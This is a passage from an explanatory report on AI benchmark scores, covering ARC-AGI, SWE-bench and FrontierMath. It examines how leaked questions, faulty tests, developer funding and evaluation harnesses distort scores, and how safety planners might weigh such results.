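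Lambert called o3 a step change as influential as GPT-4 and predicted that such models would be used extensively sooner than most people thought. Chollet speculated that o3 worked by searching through many possible lines of reasoning, using a second model to judge them. Lambert saw no evidence of that and thought the simplest explanation was that OpenAI had scaled up the methods behind o1, which it had introduced three months earlier. The disagreement matters for forecasts because a company that gains this much by scaling up an existing method can probably make similar gains again without a new idea.

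Mitchell was impressed by the scores but doubted that they measured what Chollet had set out to measure. The puzzles were meant to be solved with little or no practice and modest computing power, but o3 had trained on 300 of them and used over a thousand attempts per puzzle in the larger run. She also thought 100 puzzles were too few for strong conclusions. Her main question was whether o3 had grasped the ideas behind the puzzles or only something that happened to produce the right grids. She recalled a neural network that played the video game *Breakout* extremely well, but played far worse once researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels.

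Chollet and Lambert wrote about the pace of AI, and neither told safety researchers to change what they worked on. Hobbhahn came closer to doing so in his plan for short timelines, but he based it only partly on benchmarks.

### How quickly the price fell

Chollet's forecast about price came true within a year. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the semi-private puzzles at $11.64 per puzzle. ARC Prize, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, compared this with about $4,500 for o3-preview and calculated a 390-fold improvement in efficiency.

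The figure of 390 depends heavily on the starting point, because the larger o3 run cost far more than the smaller one and scored only 12 points higher. GPT-5.2 Pro cost a little under half as much per puzzle as the smaller run and scored 15 points higher, which is a large improvement but a much less startling one. The price has continued to fall. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a Chinese model from July 2026 that scored 89% for two cents a puzzle, about 1,300 times cheaper than the smaller o3 run.

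Some of this progress may come from familiarity with the puzzles. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour for each digit in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It believes companies' models now fit the style of the puzzles too closely, by accident or on purpose, but can't say how much this adds to their scores.

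Small specialised programs also do well. The same review describes a network with 7 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports a similar score on the public puzzles from a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half. Neither program can hold a conversation or write software, yet both roughly match the 41% the released o3 scored at its low setting. A middling ARC score is therefore poor evidence of general ability unless the reader knows what kind of system produced it.

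### How long ARC-AGI-2 lasted

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the grids but has harder puzzles, in which several rules may interact or a shape may stand for something else. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. Every puzzle is therefore solvable without training, but eWeek reported that the human panel averaged 60%, well below the 95% that Chollet had expected of a smart person.

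At the launch, language models without extended reasoning scored 0%, and the released o3 scored under 3% a month later. This was consistent with Chollet's guess that o3 would score below 30%, which may have been too generous, although he had a different version of the model in mind.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3, medium setting | 2.9% | $2.52 |
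| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software from Poetiq | 54% | about $30 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

Other models had already gone higher than DeepSeek's. By spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 69 to 75%, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy.

The competition for offline programs took longer. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), first-year entries had twelve hours and four graphics processors to solve 240 unseen puzzles without internet access, and needed 85% on the private half to win the grand prize. The best entry of 2025 scored 24%. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Yi-Chia Chen's program came first with 91.25%. An offline program cannot pass the puzzles to a company's servers, so these scores are better evidence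 of real skill at ARC than a commercial model's score, but they are weaker evidence of general ability because teams build their entries specifically for ARC.

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for five years, until o3, and ARC-AGI-2 did so for about twenty months. By then, ARC Prize had introduced ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games without instructions. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. ARC-AGI-4 is meant to measure whether AI can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

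### Did the models understand the puzzles?

In 2026, Mitchell and two colleagues tested her doubt directly, using newer models. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues gave five models the 400 public training puzzles and then checked in five ways whether they had understood each rule. A model had to:

1. write a program that carries out the rule
2. tell correct examples from faulty ones
3. invent a new example
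4. repair a faulty example
5. work backwards from an answer to a grid that could have produced it.

The three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved 84 to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way. But the five models each passed every check on only 21 to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1 to 8% of 50 puzzles that the team made by hand and the models had not seen.

Part of this gap comes from requiring a model to pass all five checks. A model that passed each check 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The team also ran most of the models at low reasoning settings to save money. The results on the new puzzles are harder to explain this way, since even the best figure, 8%, corresponds to passing each check only about 60% of the time if the checks are independent. The models also often contradicted a rule they had written down correctly. The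 team did not formally study how well people do on the same checks, so the size of the gap between models and people remains unknown.

Mitchell's doubt was therefore largely justified. A model can produce the right grid without grasping the rule as flexibly as a person who gave the same answer probably would. But the models still improved quickly, and someone who dismissed o3's score because it might not reflect human-like understanding would have failed to anticipate that.

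### Was the score an early sign?

One reading is that o3's score provided little direct evidence about risk but was an early sign of how fast reasoning models would improve. The ARC puzzles involve no chemistry, computer networks or persuasion, and a model that solves them may be useless to a criminal.

The claim about speed holds up better. ARC Prize wrote a year later that its test had "pinpointed" the arrival of reasoning models. The foundation has an interest in saying so, but later events support it. Reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and raised the record on ARC-AGI-2 from under 3% to over 50% in eight months. The larger o3 run was extremely expensive, but it showed, about a year ahead, the performance customers would be able to buy for $12 a puzzle.

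It is less clear how early a warning the o3 score gave, because scores had already been rising. Knoop's list of past scores, which Interconnects reproduced, has GPT-4o at 5%, o1-preview at 21%, o1 at 32% and o1-pro at about 50%, all in 2024. Anyone who followed these results closely would have seen the rise before 20 December, when the o3 announcement made it hard for everyone else to miss.

News about the speed of AI progress can also change an estimate of risk indirectly, because fast progress brings every hazard closer. Suppose a planner in mid-2024 thought there was a 20% chance of rapid AI progress over the next two years. A result like o3's might have had a 30% chance of appearing by December if progress was going to be rapid, and a 3% chance if not. The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises the planner's estimate of rapid progress to 71%. If the chance of some serious hazard within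 two years is 35% with rapid progress and 15% without it, the planner's estimate of that hazard rises from 19% to 29%. The same result would change the estimates of a planner who already thought rapid progress 80% likely much less.

| | Planner who expected slow progress | Planner who expected rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress, before o3 | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of rapid progress, after o3 | 71% | 98% |
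| Chance of the hazard, before o3 | 19% | 31% |
| Chance of the hazard, after o3 | 29% | 35% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate who had reason to react. If both planners should act once the hazard is more than 25% likely, as in the earlier example, o3's result changes only the decision of the planner who expected slow progress, because the other should have acted already. Even then, it changes that planner's decision only if the likelihood ratio is above 4. Someone who gave a lot of weight to the 300 training puzzles and the 81% ensemble could reasonably have estimated a lower ratio and kept the plan unchanged.

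## How much do leaked questions, faulty tests and developer ties weaken a score?

o3 had practised on ARC's public puzzles, but the rules of the hidden ones were new to it. On many other benchmarks, models have seen the test itself. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data, and it can raise a score without any gain in ability. Errors in the marking can push a score up or down. A company that pays for a test, or runs it on its own models, may also publish a flattering result that outsiders cannot easily check. It is often possible to estimate how much these faults matter.

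### How test questions reach the training data

Developers train language models on vast amounts of web text. This text can include test questions, because many benchmarks take their questions from the web and people post and discuss the rest there. Anthropic described the problem in its 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company filters test material out of its training data, but it still found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on university exams and textbooks, because homework-help sites and document collections had republished them. Anthropic could not tell how much this had helped the model, so it left the MMMU-Pro score out of the card.

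Training on similar questions has a milder effect. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of one type may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 can complete a familiar pattern. Students prepare for exams in much the same way, and this isn't considered cheating, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how well the model solves unfamiliar problems.

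Models can also find answers during the test. In SWE-bench, models repair real software. According to research cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), the task description or its comments already contained the solution for about a third of the successful repairs.

### How researchers detect leaks

A developer can search its own training data for test questions, but outsiders usually have to search the web instead, which misses many leaked questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU using both web searches and tests of model behaviour. The behavioural tests put memorisation of science and technology questions at 55.9%, about 38 percentage points higher than the web searches did.

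One behavioural test for leaked questions is to show a model the beginning of a question and ask it to continue. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model, reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. Meta's Llama3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. Qwen also completed 20% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, but none from the 2025 contest.

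This contamination had already misled researchers. Several teams had reported that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when trained with random rewards, which should teach a model nothing. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

Word-for-word completion is good evidence that a model has seen a question, but it doesn't measure how much the exposure raised the score. To measure that, researchers write new questions of the same type and difficulty and compare the results. Anthropic did this for CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in research papers, after finding most of the questions and answers in its training data. It altered 100 questions, for example by asking for the second-lowest line in a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview and leading models from Google and OpenAI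 all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, so the leak apparently made little difference.

A held-out set is a group of test items that the organisers keep from developers. If a model does much better on the items its developer could see than on equally hard held-out items, it has probably benefited from that access.

### Correcting a score for leaked questions

Suppose a share c of the questions leaked and the model always solves those. If u is its score on the unseen questions, its overall score s is:

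s = c + (1 − c)u

Solving for u gives the corrected score:

u = (s − c) / (1 − c)

A score of 80% with 30% of the questions leaked therefore corresponds to 0.50/0.70, or about 71%, on unseen questions.

| Published score | 10% leaked | 30% leaked | 65% leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 29% | impossible |
| 80% | 78% | 71% | 43% |
| 95% | 94% | 93% | 86% |

A model that always solved the leaked 65% of questions could not score only 50% overall, so one of the combinations is impossible. Correcting for leaks changes the highest scores least. A model at 95% fails so few questions that it must also do well on the ones it hasn't seen, unless most of the test has leaked. Contamination is therefore a better reason to doubt a jump from 50% to 80% than to doubt that a benchmark at 95% is close to solved.

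The formula usually gives a worst case, because the model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. On CharXiv, for example, Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.1% without tools. If half the questions had leaked and the model had answered them all correctly from memory, its score on new questions could have fallen to 72%, but its score on the altered sample did not fall.

Sometimes a direct measurement can be used in place of c. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9%. Without web access or extended reasoning, it scored 24%. Treating all of those answers as leaked lowers the score to about 83%. This correction is probably too large, since Anthropic saw the model deducing some of the answers.

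### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before programmers fixed it. Its fix must pass tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI selected the tasks from 1,699 candidates, each checked by three engineers, and published the set in August 2024. The benchmark became a standard measure of programming ability.

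Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit to find out why. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the task description. One task's tests, for example, require a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

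If 59.4% of 138 tasks are flawed, about 82 tasks are flawed, and a model that fails them all can solve at most 418 of the 500, or about 84%. This counts the other 362 tasks as sound because o3 solved them consistently. A model that scored 80.9% and failed every flawed task would have solved 97% of the sound ones. Readers of the published score would have thought that the best model still failed one task in five, when it might have failed only one sound task in thirty.

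However, some models passed tasks that should have been out of reach. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the software release that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced fixes or other details of some tasks, sometimes word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

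A model that scored 80.9%, with 31 flawed tasks among its successes, would have solved 89% of the sound tasks rather than 97%. The two faults partly cancel out, and on these assumptions the score still understates the model's performance on sound tasks.

Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, well above the supposed ceiling. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed about 51 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have memorised the fixes or guessed the hidden requirements, or OpenAI may have overestimated how hard those tasks were. Anthropic checked for memorisation by using another Claude model to compare each of Mythos Preview's solutions with the original fix. It then removed the suspicious tasks, which made up 8 to 15% of each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which had been 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points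 on any version. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the check suggests that memorisation explains only a small part of the improvement.

Independent researchers found a larger effect in other models. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the software projects without changing what the programs did, by rewording the task descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it. The scores of four models, several of them smaller and cheaper versions, fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same changes did not lower scores on tasks newer than the models, so the drop was not simply due to harder work.

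The team also questioned models about the original tasks and found signs that more than 65% of the tasks had leaked. For more than 18%, the models could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests. For a model that scores 80%, the correction formula predicts a loss of 37 points if c is 65% and 4 points if c is 18%. The observed losses are much closer to 4. Most of the leaked material seems to have helped only a little, perhaps in the way that familiarity with a project helps a human programmer.

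### The recommended replacement

In the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test made by Scale AI. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of those tasks broken (27.4%), and that a group of engineers, in another review, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

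The ceiling calculation that worked for SWE-bench Verified fails here. If no model could pass a broken task, the best possible score would be between 66% and 73%, yet one model had reached 80.3%. Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete repairs, which explains part of the gap. This was the fault engineers chose most often on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the one agents chose most often on 4.1%. Counting those tasks as passable raises the ceiling to 75% or 77%, still below 80.3%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or misleading instructions.

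Copying may account for some of these passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the projects' change histories. A planner who knows only that 30% of a benchmark is broken cannot tell whether its scores are too high or too low.

### Who owned FrontierMath

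FrontierMath was supposed to avoid leaks by keeping its questions secret. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced it in November 2024 with unpublished problems from more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. On 20 December, the day of the ARC result, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

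Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the questions, and all the solutions except those to 50 held-out problems, which Epoch AI was still finalising after o3's score came out. Many of the mathematicians did not know that an AI company was involved. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the connection, and later conceded that it should have been more open.

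A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training models on the FrontierMath problems. Critics replied that a company can gain an advantage from a test without training on it, for instance by using it to choose between versions of a model. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that Epoch AI could not vouch for it without a test on held-out problems.

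The timing also supports OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* indicates that OpenAI's evaluations used a set of 180 problems dated 26 November 2024, only 24 days before the announcement. OpenAI may have received some of the problems earlier, but it had little time to tailor a model to the complete set.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public. It scored about 10% (TechRepublic, 2025), compared with OpenAI's earlier 25%. The two results came from different models and different sets of problems. OpenAI may also have used more computing power and a better harness, the software that feeds a model tasks and runs its actions. The released o3 also did worse than the earlier model on ARC, where OpenAI had no control over the hidden puzzles. The drop therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated, but it does show that the 25% score was a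 poor guide to what customers would get.

### What the held-out problems showed

Later models provide a better test of whether access to the solutions helped OpenAI. Epoch AI compared these models' scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with their scores on held-out problems. Tiers 1 to 3 are the main part of FrontierMath, and Tier 4 is a small group of research-level problems that Epoch AI added in 2025.

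| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* finds no evidence of over-fitting, meaning too close a match to the known problems, in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the source of the GPT-5.4 Pro figures, describes neither difference as statistically significant. Only 53 of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had held-out solutions, so by a simple calculation the true advantage behind the 10-point gap there could be anywhere from −5 to 25 points. The held-out problems in Tier 4 may also just be easier. These comparisons suggest that a large benefit from access is unlikely on Tier 4, but a moderate one is still possible on Tiers 1 to 3. They do not directly test the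 o3 score of 2024.

Models also improved on mathematics problems that could not have leaked into their training data. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Anthropic had stopped collecting training data for Claude Mythos Preview, and the model scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three AI models graded the solutions. Two were Anthropic's, but the third, from Google, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

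Epoch AI also maintains a list of unsolved research problems, which have no answer key to leak. AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that the mathematician who contributed one of these problems confirmed the model's solution, and that three other models then solved it too. The funding affair was a good reason to distrust o3's 25%, but anyone who dismissed the score because of it would have underestimated how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

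### How errors hid what models could do

FrontierMath also contained faulty problems, which lowered models' scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly the same. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5's score on the corrected Tier 4 as 88%.

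The errors had affected forecasts as well as scores. Before the audit, Epoch AI had found that at least one model had solved each of 57% of the problems, and it estimated that even unlimited attempts by those models would level off below 70%. Much of this apparent limit on the models' mathematical ability probably came from errors in the benchmark. If 42% of the problems were faulty, only 58% were sound, which is almost exactly the share that models had solved. The match may be partly a coincidence, because an error does not always make a problem unsolvable.

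### How large a discount to apply

For an old public test with no fresh parallel version, a reasonable starting point is to deduct 5 to 15 points from a score of around 80%, which roughly matches what Chen and colleagues measured. The deduction should be smaller near the top of the scale, where the formula limits the effect of a leak. If a parallel test exists, its score should replace the estimate. For example, there is little reason to deduct anything from a score on CharXiv's altered questions.

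Faulty items need a different correction. If the tests wrongly reject good answers, dividing the score by the share of sound items gives a better estimate, as long as the model fails the faulty ones. This raises a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 97%. If the tests accept wrong answers, the score should be lowered instead. When a benchmark has both faults, as SWE-bench Pro does, only retesting on a corrected version can establish the true score.

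A developer's own score is best treated as provisional. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra changed one benchmark score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% within three hours, then to 83% the next day. OpenAI said that it always verifies results before publication and that adjustments between drafts are normal. A lead of a few points in such a table means very little. But a jump from 2% to 25% is too large for ordinary reporting errors to explain, and a safety planner has reason to care about what a company can achieve internally even if customers cannot buy it yet.

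The planner can also include these doubts in the likelihood ratio. The strong test in the earlier example had a 60% chance of saturating if the danger was near and a 10% chance if it was not. Suppose that leaks or marking errors would produce the same high score in a fifth of the cases where the test would not otherwise have saturated. The two chances become 68% and 28%, and the ratio falls from 6 to 2.4. The planner's estimate then rises from 20% to 38% instead of 60%, which is still above the 25% threshold for acting.

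Errors that hide a model's ability cause the opposite problem. Someone who planned to act when a model reached 90% on SWE-bench Verified would have set the threshold above the highest score a model could earn honestly. A model could have solved every sound task without reaching it.

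## How much of a score depends on spending, software and effort?

One model can get two very different scores on the same test, even when the questions are secret and the answer key is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, and the higher score cost less. A benchmark score depends on the harness, the budget and the level of elicitation (the effort spent on getting the model to do its best), as well as on the model itself.

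### What repeated attempts can buy

The simplest way to buy a better score is to let the model try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 2% chance per attempt therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, over 100 attempts.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
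|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 89% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At $1 per attempt, the model with a 2% chance of success needs 50 attempts on average, so each success costs about $50. It would therefore be wrong to treat the model as practically unable to do the task when a user has $50 to spend.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. A model that scores 2% on a test might have a 2% chance of solving each question, or it might solve the same 2% of the questions every time and never solve the others. In the second case, the score stays at 2% even after a thousand attempts.

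Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer. This is easy for a password, which either works or doesn't, but much harder for a plan for a laboratory experiment. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones, and the system stops at the first answer the checker accepts. Out of 10,000 attempts by the model with a 2% chance, the checker would accept 200 correct answers and 98 wrong ones, so the final answer would be right only 67% of the time, however large the budget. If the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers, this would fall to 29%.

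A system without a checker can sample many answers and submit the most common one, as o3 appears to have done on ARC-AGI-1. This works when the right answer comes up more often than any other, but a right answer that comes up only 2% of the time will usually not be submitted. This may partly explain why o3's much larger run scored only 12 points higher.

Real hazards differ in how many attempts they allow. An attacker who downloads a copy of the software can search it for flaws thousands of times without anyone noticing. If the target is instead a login page that locks after five failures, an attacker using the same model has a 10% chance of succeeding rather than 87%.

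### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 shows the effect of the harness unusually well because ARC Prize has published scores for the same models on two different harnesses. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark, which consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player isn't told what the keys do, what the shapes stand for or how to win, and has to work this out by experimenting. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

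Players score well only if they finish with few actions. For each level, ARC Prize takes the number of actions that a fairly efficient human needed and compares it with the AI's number:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI scores 25% on that level. If it needed 100, it scores 1%. An AI that beats the human gets a small, limited bonus.

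Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15. An AI that completes the first three levels as efficiently as the human scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores 10%.

This formula deters brute force. Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, a research company, won a preview of the competition with a program that tried a huge number of actions and pursued only those that changed the screen. Its results collapsed once the organisers began to score efficiency, as he explained in an interview with the podcaster Tim Scarfe.

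Low scores are also easy to misread. ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times as many actions as the median human on a level, so an AI that finished every level just inside that limit would score only about 4%. A score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

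When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 that spring, and Claude Opus 4.8 then set a record of 1.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% about two weeks later. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

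OpenAI suspected that the harness was lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how two staff members read through the model's games and found two causes. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from a list of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

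OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. The model kept its reasoning between actions and summarized the record when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

The tripling therefore started from GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% on the easier public games, not its official 7.8% on the hidden ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the new 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the hidden games. If the two settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's official score by the same factor, it would have reached about 22%, still behind Opus 5.

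Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument. He objected to harnesses built for the benchmark, but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. ARC Prize now runs models in two ways, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long records, as OpenAI had recommended.

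| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The last three figures for the Standard harness come from Faisal's report on the foundation's December announcement. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness, but its figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores Faisal reports. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 also appears in *Results*, so it is probably an adapter score too.

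The harness changes the ranking as well as the scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the Standard harness and trails it by 2 on the adapter. The choice of harness also affects whether the benchmark counts as saturated. With the adapter, all four models are within 3 points of the maximum, while their scores on the Standard harness span more than 30 points. A planner who had decided to act when any Google model reached 50% would have acted on Gemini 4 Argon's adapter score but not on its Standard score, which was 0.2 points too low.

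### Why the better score was cheaper

More spending does not always mean a higher score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the score and cost of each run on the 55 hidden games used to test commercial models. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
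| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

On both harnesses, runs with more reasoning cost less because the model finished the games in fewer actions and so made fewer calls to OpenAI's servers. The adapter saved money in a similar way. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on games the model solved with both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort without the adapter.

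Constantin also traced a misleading comparison that spread widely at the launch, including in her own publication. The comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra, the newer model, scored 62.7%, which is 55 points higher than Sol. The adapter added another 37 points.

However, this split depends on whether the adapter or the change of model is counted first. Results on the public games loosely suggest that the adapter would have raised GPT-5.6 Sol to about 22%. If so, the adapter adds only 14 points, and switching to the newer model adds the other 78. A better harness helps most when the model is good enough to use it. The headline "came from a harness, not the model" is too simple, because no published result shows an older model near 100% on the hidden games.

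### How far elicitation can go

Older models got close to 100% on the public games. NVIDIA (2026) connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, a general coding agent it had first used to speed up programs for graphics processors. AVO gives the model tools and a lasting memory, and a supervising program steps in when progress stalls. The system completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%, which NVIDIA compares with a baseline of 30% for the model alone. That baseline matches Opus 5's official score on the hidden games, so it may not be a score on the public games.

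Other teams reached similar scores with different designs. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan moves. The Strands Agents team, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, reported 99.95% with software that stores the full history of a game and retrieves only the relevant parts. These systems all have better memory than the Standard harness provides, which suggests that a lack of memory held the models back more than any inability to reason about the games.

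GPT-5.6 Sol has the clearest record because three of its scores come from the same 25 games:

- 13.3% with the Standard harness
- 38.3% with OpenAI's two general settings
- 95.4% with the harness that Zeng and colleagues built.

Nobody retrained the model between these results. The first two scores alone would have told a planner very little about the third.

The 95.4% is somewhat inflated. Zeng and colleagues first ran the model at its second-highest effort, then reran every game that had scored below 80% at maximum effort and kept the better result. Keeping the better of two runs raises the average even if the extra effort doesn't help. For example, a model that scores 60% or 90% on a game with equal probability averages 75%, but rerunning each 60% once and keeping the higher score raises the average to 82.5%. This can explain a few points of the gain, but not a rise from 38% to 95%.

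Scores on public games are also weaker evidence because ARC Prize made these games easier than the hidden ones, and because anyone can study them before building a harness. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

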